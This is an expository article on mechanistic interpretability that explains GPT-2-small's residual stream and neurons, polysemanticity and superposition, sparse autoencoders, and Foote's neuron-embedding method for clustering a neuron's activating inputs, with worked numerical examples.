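# Neuron embeddings for polysemantic neurons, compared with directions in the residual stream

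## Neurons, the residual stream and directions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its output by analysing its internal workings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the aim as turning a network's learned parameters into algorithms, pseudocode and components that a person can follow. Older explanation methods mostly measure which parts of an input influenced a decision, while researchers in this field try to identify the computation that leads from the input to the decision.

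Neurons, the individual hidden units of a network, are an obvious choice of parts for explaining it, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) still studies individual neurons, and sorts the inputs that activate each one by what in the input activated it. Other researchers look for directions, which are patterns across many units of a layer. Both approaches rely on the same few components, all of which are present in one small language model.

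### A token's path through GPT-2-small

GPT-2-small is the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page, it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a context of up to 1,024 tokens, and 12 blocks in sequence. Each block consists of an attention layer with 12 heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer.

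Suppose the text is "They fished from the river bank", and follow the last token, "bank". The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for this token and adds a second vector of the same length for its position in the text. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream at that token. Every block then reads from this running vector and adds to it:

stream after the block = stream before the block + attention output + MLP output

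*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream's vector into 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token.

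The attention layer moves information between tokens. One of its heads might copy information from the vector at "river" into the vector at "bank", which would help distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank. The MLP layer, which contains the neurons, processes each token's vector separately. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.configuration_gpt2*, the MLP layer is by default four times as wide as the stream. That gives 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in total, or 48 per dimension of the stream.

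Write h for the vector that the MLP layer receives at "bank". This is the stream after the attention layer has added its output, and after layer normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales the vector. (Apart from a scale factor that varies with the input, one can fold this step into the neighbouring weights, and Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their analysis.) Neuron number j has a vector of 768 input weights wⱼ, a single number bⱼ called its bias, and a vector of 768 output weights vⱼ. Its activation is

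aⱼ = GELU(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

The dot product wⱼ · h multiplies each of the 768 numbers in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. GELU is the nonlinear function: it passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. It is a smooth relative of the simpler ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with exactly zero. The layer then adds to the stream

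m = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂v₃₀₇₂

plus a constant vector. So each neuron contributes a fixed vector, its output weights, scaled by how strongly it fired.

For example, suppose the stream has three dimensions instead of 768, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a neuron has input weights (1, 0.5, 2) and bias −1. Multiplying each entry of h by its weight gives 2, −0.5 and 1, which sum to 2.5. Adding the bias gives 1.5, and GELU(1.5) is about 1.4. If the output weights are (0, 1, −1), the neuron adds (0, 1.4, −1.4) to the stream.

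If the same neuron receives a different input, (0, 1, 1), the products are 0, 0.5 and 2, which also sum to 2.5. The neuron fires exactly as strongly and adds exactly the same vector, even though different parts of the input produced the sum. The two cases therefore can't be told apart from the activation alone. A neuron embedding keeps the separate products, which do differ.

Geometrically, for an h of fixed length, the dot product is largest when h points in the same direction as w and zero when the two are at right angles. A neuron's activation therefore depends only on h's position along one line in the 768-dimensional stream.

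### Reading a neuron from its dataset examples

A neuron's weights are 768 unlabelled numbers, so researchers usually start from its behaviour. They run the model over a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation at every token and keep the passages where it fired most strongly, which are called its dataset examples. Someone then reads these passages, with the activating token marked, and looks for what they have in common. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the marked token and the words before it can have affected the activation. If every passage is in French, a natural guess is that the neuron responds to French text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes such a neuron. Researchers call a neuron that responds to one feature monosemantic.

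A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a neuron in a small one-layer language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Dataset examples alone cannot show whether such a neuron responds to a real mixture or to one broad concept that the reader has missed. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, investigated this question for a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to make the neuron fire harder. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that cats and cars share.

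Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace a computation from one layer to the next. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers can't consider individually.

Dataset examples can also mislead about neurons that look simple. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may all fit one explanation while weaker ones fit another, and Foote warns that a rare second behaviour is easy to miss among many examples of a common one. For that reason, Olah and colleagues treated dataset examples as only one of seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. They also drew artificial curves, rotated real images to see when the neurons stopped firing, and inspected the weights into and out of the neurons. They concede that even all seven arguments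 together do not fully exclude a rare second trigger.

The equations above also imply that dataset examples show when a neuron fires but not how it then changes the residual stream, because that depends on its output weights. For any unit of analysis, Bricken and colleagues ask for both an account of the inputs that activate it and a consistent account of its effect on later layers.

### Directions and the privileged basis

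A layer's activations for one token are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space. This space has 768 dimensions for GPT-2-small's residual stream and 3,072 for the neurons of one of its MLP layers. A direction is a vector d in that space, and d · h measures how far the activation h extends along it. Olah and colleagues equivalently define a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is a direction in which d has a one in one position and zeros everywhere else.

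Directions became interesting because some of them seem to carry meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, recall a well-known result on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" thus serves as a gender direction. Generalising from cases like this, they suppose that a layer's activation is a sum

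h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and each x says how strongly that feature is present. This is a hypothesis about networks, and a layer need not be built so.

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too loose because "cat plus car" would then count as much as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which is too strict because a protein-folding network may rely on chemical structure that nobody has described yet. The third, which they preferred, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. From here on, "feature" more loosely means a property of the input that the network represents.

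If features are directions, a researcher has no special reason to inspect the coordinate axes of the residual stream. Suppose we rotate every vector in the stream by a matrix R and apply the same rotation to all the weights that read from the stream or write to it. Rotation preserves dot products, so (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h. Every neuron has the same activation as before, and the model makes the same predictions, apart from a slight dependence on the axes in layer normalisation. Yet each of the 768 coordinates now holds a different number, so the model's behaviour does not depend on information being stored along particular axes.

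The same rotation doesn't work for neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, if two neurons have weighted sums (1, −1), then ReLU, used here for simplicity, gives activations (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the axes therefore changes what the layer computes.

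Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for such axes. A privileged basis makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons, but does not guarantee that they will. One proposed reason they often don't is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

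Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish the MLP activations, the aⱼ above, from the MLP output m. The activations have a privileged basis, but the output weights then map them to m in the stream's 768 coordinates, where the axes are arbitrary.

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary by design, but in trained transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if all axes are alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined this in a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a variant with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It learned as well as the original, and the unusually large coordinates disappeared from its stream, so a transformer does not need special axes to work. They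 provisionally attribute the large coordinates to the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes in which the weights are stored as special.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Without privileged axes, a researcher has to find the interesting directions in some other way. One can construct them by hand, as with "man" and "woman", but only for properties one has already thought of. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to learn a large set of directions from the activations alone. It is a separate small network, which researchers train after the language model is finished. Bricken and colleagues write it in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a number for each of many units:

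fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ holds the encoder weights of unit i, cᵢ is its bias, and b is an offset common to all units. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from these numbers:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a vector of length one, the direction that belongs to unit i. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity term, penalises total activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero for any given input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. A wide SAE trained on only the first term could copy x without finding any structure in it, while one trained on only the second would set every fᵢ to zero.

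An SAE usually has far more units than its input vector has dimensions. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of such units, lists an SAE for GPT-2-small's residual stream with 24,576 units, 32 for each of the stream's 768 dimensions. Recovering 24,576 numbers from 768 is feasible only if nearly all of the 24,576 are zero, so the method assumes that few features are present at any one token.

An SAE's encoder formula has the same form as a neuron's equation, a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, so one can collect dataset examples for an SAE unit too. But the unit is not part of the language model. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is fundamentally composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. Their SAEs took the activations of an MLP layer's neurons as input, but the same method works on the residual stream.

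A transcoder has nearly the same design as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output, m, from that layer's input, h, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input. The prediction passes through a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at a time. Arora and colleagues describe transcoders as learning to express the nonlinear computation of an MLP in a larger, sparse space.

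Researchers do not always distinguish between what a neuron responds to and what a layer represents. The architecture already defines each neuron, so explaining one means listing the one or more kinds of input that activate it. Explaining what a layer represents requires finding the directions themselves, which the architecture does not specify, as well as what each one stands for. A single feature may be spread over hundreds of neurons.

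## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

If a layer spreads each feature over many neurons, then each neuron helps represent many features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives an invented example. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Neither neuron alone identifies a car wheel, but only a car wheel activates both, so a later layer that reads both can recognise it. Real neurons can look just as mixed. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in GPT-2-medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and prepositions such as "of" and "in".

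Sorting a neuron's inputs can separate the features mixed in it only if those features mostly activate the neuron on different inputs and reach it through different parts of its input vector. Whether they do depends on why the neuron came to mix features, and researchers have proposed several causes.

### More features than dimensions

The most common explanation is superposition. To study it in isolation, Elhage and colleagues built the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which they could choose the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

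h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in h. The network reads the feature back by taking the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adding a bias and applying ReLU. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighting each feature's error by an importance Iᵢ.

Elhage and colleagues also trained the model without the ReLU. That version always stored the m most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. Its loss has roughly this form:

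loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum in the loss falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference, which arises when two directions overlap and each feature disturbs the reading of the other. Storing more features than dimensions never lowers the total loss in the linear model, but it can with the ReLU if the features are sparse.

A network with two dimensions for five features stores more of them as they become sparser. When every feature is always active, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

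Take a regular pentagon whose directions have length one. Neighbouring directions lie 72° apart, and cos 72° is about 0.31, so a feature with value 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each of its neighbours. The two remaining directions lie 144° away, where the reading is −0.81. These are the readings Wᵀh, before the bias and the ReLU, for three different inputs:

| Active features (value 1 each) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
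|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the network can mostly correct the readings. ReLU turns −0.81 into zero, and a negative bias removes the 0.31. The bias also lowers feature 1's own reading, so the network lengthens the feature directions to compensate. The correction is imperfect because feature values vary. If the bias and lengths are set so that a value of 1 is read as exactly 1 and the neighbours' readings are zero, a value of 0.5 is read as about 0.28.

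Such a repair fails when features 1 and 3 are active together, because feature 2 then has the strongest reading even though it is inactive. When all five features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and h is the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder could tell those two cases apart.

Sparsity determines how often such inputs occur. At 90% sparsity, about 33% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only 8% contain two or more. Storing three additional features therefore helps the network on many inputs and causes harmful interference on few. If all features are always active, the interference occurs on every input.

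Interference is also much weaker in a large layer than in two dimensions. A space with m dimensions can hold only m directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the mean squared overlap between evenly spread directions as 1/m. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2-small's residual stream, the typical interference is therefore about 0.036, compared with 0.31 in the pentagon.

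The toy model's hidden vector h does not pass through a nonlinearity, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. But if its two coordinates were neurons and feature 1 lay along the horizontal axis, the vertical neuron would receive 0.95 from feature 2 and 0.59 from feature 3. It would be polysemantic, and both features would appear in its dataset examples.

Sorting should work fairly well on this vertical neuron, since most inputs that activate it contain only one of the two features. It would work less well on the horizontal neuron, which receives 1 from feature 1 and only 0.31 from each of features 2 and 5. That neuron's strongest examples would nearly all contain feature 1, so sorting only those would mostly miss features 2 and 5. Even perfect sorting would show only what one neuron contributes to each feature, while a feature's direction depends on both neurons.

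How a network arranges features also depends on which ones occur together. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues tended to place features that never occur together in opposite directions, and features that always occur together at right angles. This helps sorting, because features that share a dimension then rarely share an input. However, when the network lacked room for two features that always occur together, it sometimes stored only their sum. Sorting cannot separate those features, because the network no longer represents them separately.

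### Which features have to share

Interference explains why sharing can pay, but not which features a network will make share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a question of dividing up a scarce resource. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1. Each feature in the pentagon has capacity 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, and the five add up to two dimensions.

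Total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions, so training should give each unit of capacity to the feature where it reduces the loss most. Two features share dimensions only if each gets some capacity but less than a full dimension, and a little more capacity for either would reduce the loss by the same amount.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small model whose neurons square their inputs. In their solution, v is a feature's importance, and k is the average fourth power of its value, with values scaled to mean zero and variance one. Rare features have a high k. For example, if a feature is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, where it equals plus or minus some fixed number, then k = 1/p. The threshold λ is higher when the model has fewer dimensions to divide among the features. Features with v below 2λ/(k − 1) are not represented, those with v above λ each get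 a full dimension, and those in between share dimensions.

A feature that is present on one input in eleven has a k of 11. The model does not represent it if its importance is below 0.2λ, and gives it 0.375 of a dimension if its importance is 0.5λ. No sharing occurs if k is 3 or less, which for this kind of feature means it is present on at least a third of inputs.

A language model that behaved like this would represent its most important features cleanly and mix the moderately important ones. Sorting should then be most useful for neurons that carry moderately important features. But rotating W does not change capacity, so even a feature with a full dimension to itself may not line up with a neuron.

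### Mixed neurons without a shortage of dimensions

Neurons can be polysemantic just because the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, but each is at 45° to the neuron axes. The second neuron therefore responds equally to both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features.

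The nonlinearity somewhat favors features that line up with neurons, so this arrangement needs an explanation. Lawrence Chan, in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, suggests that training often stops at good but suboptimal solutions. Sparse features rarely occur together, so a neuron that mixes two of them rarely causes errors, and the pressure to separate them is weak. He trained small networks on tasks such as taking absolute values, which have a clean solution with one feature per neuron. The networks often got stuck at a slightly worse, mixed solution. When he made them much wider, they reached zero error, but their neurons were still mixed.

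In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) describe how a neuron can come to respond to unrelated features by accident. Random starting weights may make one neuron respond slightly more than others to two different features, and training then strengthens that overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity and found that either noise in the neurons or a penalty on their activity can produce it.

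Unrelated features can often end up on the same neuron by chance. If 1,000 features each landed at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about 500 pairs of features would share a neuron. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that a constant fraction of such collisions can persist even when neurons outnumber features. Sharing does little harm as long as the two features rarely occur together, but it is less clear how much sharing would persist among features that often do.

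Training noise may also do the opposite and spread one feature over several neurons. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) includes the hypothesis that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages redundant copies of a feature, so that the neurons holding them respond to a mix of features.

Sorting a neuron's inputs into groups can separate its features in all of these cases, provided that the features usually occur in different inputs. It works best for incidental polysemanticity, where each feature sits largely on one neuron, so a group of that neuron's inputs covers nearly the whole feature. If a layer has only rotated its features, a researcher could instead look for a single rotation of the whole layer that undoes the mixing. No rotation can do this under superposition, because the layer has more features than dimensions.

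Other mixed neurons are a product of the computation itself. Chan gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers. A layer of ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly, but it can approximate squares and use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

A neuron that helps compute (x + y)² fires when x is large and also when y is large. Someone who varies one number at a time would call it polysemantic. Sorting the inputs that activate it would probably produce one group with large x and another with large y. This would be misleading, because the neuron responds to x + y.

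### Features that are not directions

All the causes above assume that a network represents features as directions. If so, doubling a layer's activations should strengthen its features without changing which ones are present. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* tests this on InceptionV1, where rescaling one layer's activations could change an image's label from "cougar" to "fire screen", or from "Shetland sheepdog" to "dishrag".

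Chan points out that InceptionV1 includes a normalisation step with fixed values, so the result may not carry over to current transformers. He also thinks that most of what networks represent is linear, because methods that assume linearity have worked well. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, can detect many properties, and adding a direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour predictably. Where meaning does depend on magnitude, though, a method that groups inputs only by activation direction would put two different meanings into one group.

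A stranger possibility is that a network has no features in the usual sense. Theorists have constructed networks that store memorised answers as binary digits in their weights and extract the right digits for each input. A neuron in such a network would respond to an arbitrary set of inputs, and any groups among them would be meaningless. Chan considers these constructions too contrived for ordinary training to produce, because many of them need weights more precise than computers store. He does not rule out something similar in a network that must memorise a lot of unstructured data.

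### One concept that people do not recognise

Some neurons may only seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on Chan's post offered entropy as an analogy. A neuron tracking entropy would fire more when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so someone who did not know the concept would conclude that it responds to two unrelated things. Chan agreed that this example was more central than his own, which used multiplication.

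*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a set of inputs. The set of inputs that activates a neuron is then a concept, so the neuron is polysemantic only relative to the sets that people have named. This definition seems too broad, because any arbitrary list of inputs would count as one concept.

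A more useful test is whether a proposed concept predicts new cases. If a neuron that fires for cats and cars responds to sleekness, it should also fire for snakes and ferrets. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers tried this and found no such response. That fits the images that Olah and colleagues generated for their cat-and-car neuron. This is evidence against sleekness, but a concept that nobody has thought of yet could still explain the neuron.

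Clustering a neuron's inputs into separate groups does not show that the network treats those groups as separate features. If a neuron responds to one unfamiliar concept that appears in two kinds of text, a clustering method may divide its inputs into two groups that really do differ, and a reader will then give each group a familiar name.

### Evidence from language models

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in real language models by studying compound words. A model receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Such phrases are good candidates for superposition because each is rare and there are probably an enormous number of them. The researchers took 21 compounds and searched for neurons that fire on the full phrase but not when either word appears with a different word. For each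 compound, they found many individual neurons that made the distinction almost perfectly.

A simplified neuron shows how this might work. Suppose it adds 1 if the previous word is "social", adds 1 if the current word is "security", and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when both are present. If the same neuron also adds 1 for "prime" as the previous word and 1 for "factors" as the current word, it will detect "prime factors" too, but it will also fire on "social factors". Shi and colleagues describe a construction that solves this problem with many neurons. Each neuron reads a random selection of inputs, and the network detects a pair by averaging all the neurons that read both inputs in the pair. The false alarms differ from neuron to neuron, so they mostly average out.

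Gurnee and colleagues showed that an idealised model of this kind should have large input weights and large negative biases, and they used this pattern as supporting evidence. The negative bias suppresses partial matches, and the large weights let a full match overcome it. Gurnee and colleagues considered their compound-word neurons the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, their results show that early layers tend to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers contain some neurons dedicated to a single high-level feature.

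The neurons' selectivity is good evidence that several of them respond to the same compound. Inferring superposition also requires that the features outnumber the neurons, in which case some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But the researchers did not count the features in any layer. They probed only 21 phrases and inferred the rest from how many phrases the language contains.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, question how much of the measured polysemanticity involves different concepts. A neuron that fires on both "river bank" and a bank that lends money may just be responding to the word "bank". They took 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from a corpus with human-labeled word senses and compared MLP neuron activations across pairs of sentences. Some pairs used the same word in different senses, and others expressed the same meaning with different words.

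In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. In this data, about 57% of the input pairs that made neurons look polysemantic shared a word.

They warn that 57% is not an estimate for text in general, because they chose only ambiguous words. Their correction to the usual polysemanticity score, which they describe as conservative, reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons flagged as polysemantic.

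The claim that the overlap does not come just from the word's starting vector is also weaker than it appears. The reported score measures how much more overlap a shared word produces than a shared meaning, where 1 means the overlap is due entirely to the word. The starting vectors alone scored between 0.71 and 0.88, while GPT-2's first MLP layer scored 0.74 and its last scored 0.29. Much of the overlap could therefore be carried over from the input.

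Even so, the experiment is a useful check on any method that sorts inputs. The method should put a neuron's river and finance examples of "bank" in one group if the neuron responds only to the word itself, and in two groups if it responds to something different in each sense.

### What toy models show about trained networks

The toy models show that ordinary training can make a layer represent more features than it has dimensions, and they identify conditions that make this more likely. They cannot show how much of the polysemanticity in a language model comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear which of their results generalise to real networks.

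The amount of superposition depends on settings that differ between models. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which has 1,000 features, frequent features are more likely to be represented, and changing the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changes how many features the model stores. A shortage of neurons isn't required for polysemanticity, since Lecomte and colleagues produced polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

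The basic toy model also assumes that features are independent and equally rare, and its loss penalises any positive interference, however small. Chan doubts that real networks work like this. He cites work at Google DeepMind in which sparse autoencoders that round small positive values to zero did better than ordinary ones on a language model's activations, which suggests that real networks tolerate small interference.

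Storing features is also easier than computing new ones from them, and MLP neurons do the computing. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that take in binary features and output combinations such as "A and B". A layer of width m can store exponentially many features, but a network of fixed depth and precision can compute only about m²/log m combinations if it must be able to compute any set of them. The exponential figure for storage is therefore a poor guide to how many features the neurons of an MLP layer can compute.

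Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but the output matrix is one place where a rough count is possible. GPT-2-small has about 65 tokens in its vocabulary for each dimension of its residual stream, so if each token counts as a feature, their directions must overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats tokens this way. Its toy model predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows, an exponent of 1. The measured exponent in real language models is 0.91 ± 0.04.

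Shi and colleagues accept this as support for superposition in the output matrix, but not as an explanation of the rest of the network. For a hidden layer, they would want evidence that the feature directions overlap and that a decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions. Labels for polysemantic neurons are not evidence of either, because superposition, a rotation or an accident of training could all produce the same labels.

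## How neuron embeddings work

Grouping the inputs that activate a neuron requires a measure of how similar two inputs are for that neuron. A neuron's strongest dataset examples all have roughly the same activation, so activation can't distinguish them. Foote instead compares the individual products in the neuron's weighted sum.

### Definition and clustering procedure

Let h be the vector that the MLP layer receives at one token, and w the neuron's input weights. The neuron embedding is their elementwise product:

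e = h ⊙ w, which means eᵢ = hᵢwᵢ

In GPT-2-small, e has 768 entries, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. Their sum is the dot product in the neuron's equation:

e₁ + e₂ + … + e₇₆₈ = w · h

Foote describes e as the first stage of computing the activation, followed by the sum and the activation function. GPT-2 also adds the neuron's bias after the sum, but the bias is the same for every input, so it does not affect the sorting.

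A neuron with weights (1, 0.5, 2) has a weighted sum of 2.5 on both (2, −1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 1), but the embeddings of these inputs are (2, −0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5, 2). Most of the first input's sum comes from the first coordinate, while most of the second's comes from the third.

Foote's procedure for one neuron has four steps:

1. Collect up to 100 dataset examples whose activation is at least 75% of the highest value on record for the neuron.
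2. In each example, find the token with the highest activation and compute e from the vector h at that token.
3. For every pair of examples, compute the distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
4. Start with each example in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters. Stop when no two clusters are within a distance of 0.5.

The distance is 0 for embeddings that point the same way, 1 for embeddings at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. The threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. The embeddings (2, −0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5, 2) are 0.63 apart (calculated here), so they would stay in separate clusters if they were a neuron's only two examples. For larger clusters, the threshold applies to the average distance between their members.

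Foote calls the resulting groups feature clusters. The number of clusters depends largely on the threshold and does not have to be chosen in advance. Related behaviours of a neuron tend to merge earlier than unrelated ones, so the order of the merges indicates how related they are.

The second step reduces each example to a single token. The embedding e can reflect earlier words, but only through the information that attention layers have already copied from them into h. Foote acknowledges this limit and suggests combining the embeddings of several tokens, perhaps in proportion to their activations.

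### How the weights change the distances

Let p and q be the vectors that the neuron receives in two examples. The cosine similarity of their embeddings is

cos(e_p, e_q) = Σ wᵢ²pᵢqᵢ / (√(Σ wᵢ²pᵢ²) × √(Σ wᵢ²qᵢ²))

This is the usual formula for the cosine of p and q, except that the terms for coordinate i are multiplied by wᵢ². Doubling wᵢ makes coordinate i count four times as much, and a coordinate with wᵢ = 0 drops out. The sign of wᵢ and the length of w make no difference.

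For example, if a ReLU neuron with weights (2, 2, 0) and no bias has a weighted sum of 2 in three contexts, its activation is 2 in all three.

| Context | Input h | Weighted sum | Neuron embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 3) | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| A2 | (1, 0, −3) | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 3) | 2 | (0, 2, 0) |

Clustering the raw vectors h and clustering the embeddings give different results (distances calculated here):

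| Pair | Distance between raw vectors | Distance between neuron embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| A1 and B | 0.1 | 1 |
| A2 and B | 1.9 | 1 |

Grouping the raw vectors with a threshold of 0.5 puts A1 with B and leaves A2 alone. The third coordinate dominates the distances, although it has no influence on this neuron. It might record whether the text is formal or casual, for instance. The embeddings remove that coordinate, so A1 and A2 form one group and B another.

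The weights of a trained neuron are almost never exactly zero, so in practice almost every coordinate still counts, in proportion to its squared weight. Foote's intuition is that the input weights represent what the neuron is "looking for" and the embedding represents what it found. In GPT-2-small, neuron embeddings produced denser and better separated clusters than the raw vectors.

### The link to gradient times input

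Neuron embeddings are closely related to gradient times input, an older attribution method. This method multiplies the value of each input coordinate by the rate at which the output changes with that coordinate, which gives each coordinate a score for how much it contributed.

An active ReLU neuron has activation w · h + b. Increasing hᵢ by a small amount increases the activation by wᵢ times that amount, so the gradient with respect to h is w. Gradient times input is therefore w ⊙ h, which is the neuron embedding. Its entries add up to the activation minus the bias. For an inactive ReLU neuron, the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero.

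For a GELU neuron with weighted sum plus bias z, the gradient is w multiplied by the slope of GELU at z:

gradient times input = GELU′(z) × e

The neuron with weights (1, 0.5, 2) and a bias of −1 has z = 1.5 on the input (2, −1, 0.5). The activation function's slope at this z is about 1.13, so gradient times input gives (2.26, −0.56, 1.13), while the embedding is (2, −0.5, 1) (calculated here). The two vectors point in the same direction, so cosine similarity, which ignores length, treats them as identical. The slope is positive whenever z is above about −0.75, as it is for any strong dataset example, so both methods produce the same clusters.

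A neuron embedding thus attributes the neuron's activation to the coordinates of its input. PURE, a clustering method from 2024, instead attributes the activation to the neurons of an earlier layer. This raises the question of whether the coordinates are a sensible choice for Foote's method.

### The effect of rotating the axes

Foote argues that neuron embeddings reduce the risk of adding structure that does not reflect the model's computation, because they use only quantities that the model computes. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they remove this risk.

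A model multiplies each hᵢ by wᵢ and adds up the products. Only the total reaches the nonlinearity, so nothing later in the network depends on how much each coordinate contributed to it.

The three contexts above illustrate the difficulty. A1 and A2 differ by (0, 0, 6), and A1 and B differ by (1, −1, 0). Both differences have a dot product of zero with w, so neither affects the neuron's activation. The first disappears in the embeddings because it lies along an axis with zero weight. The second appears as a change of feature because it is spread over two axes with large weights, whose contributions to the dot product cancel.

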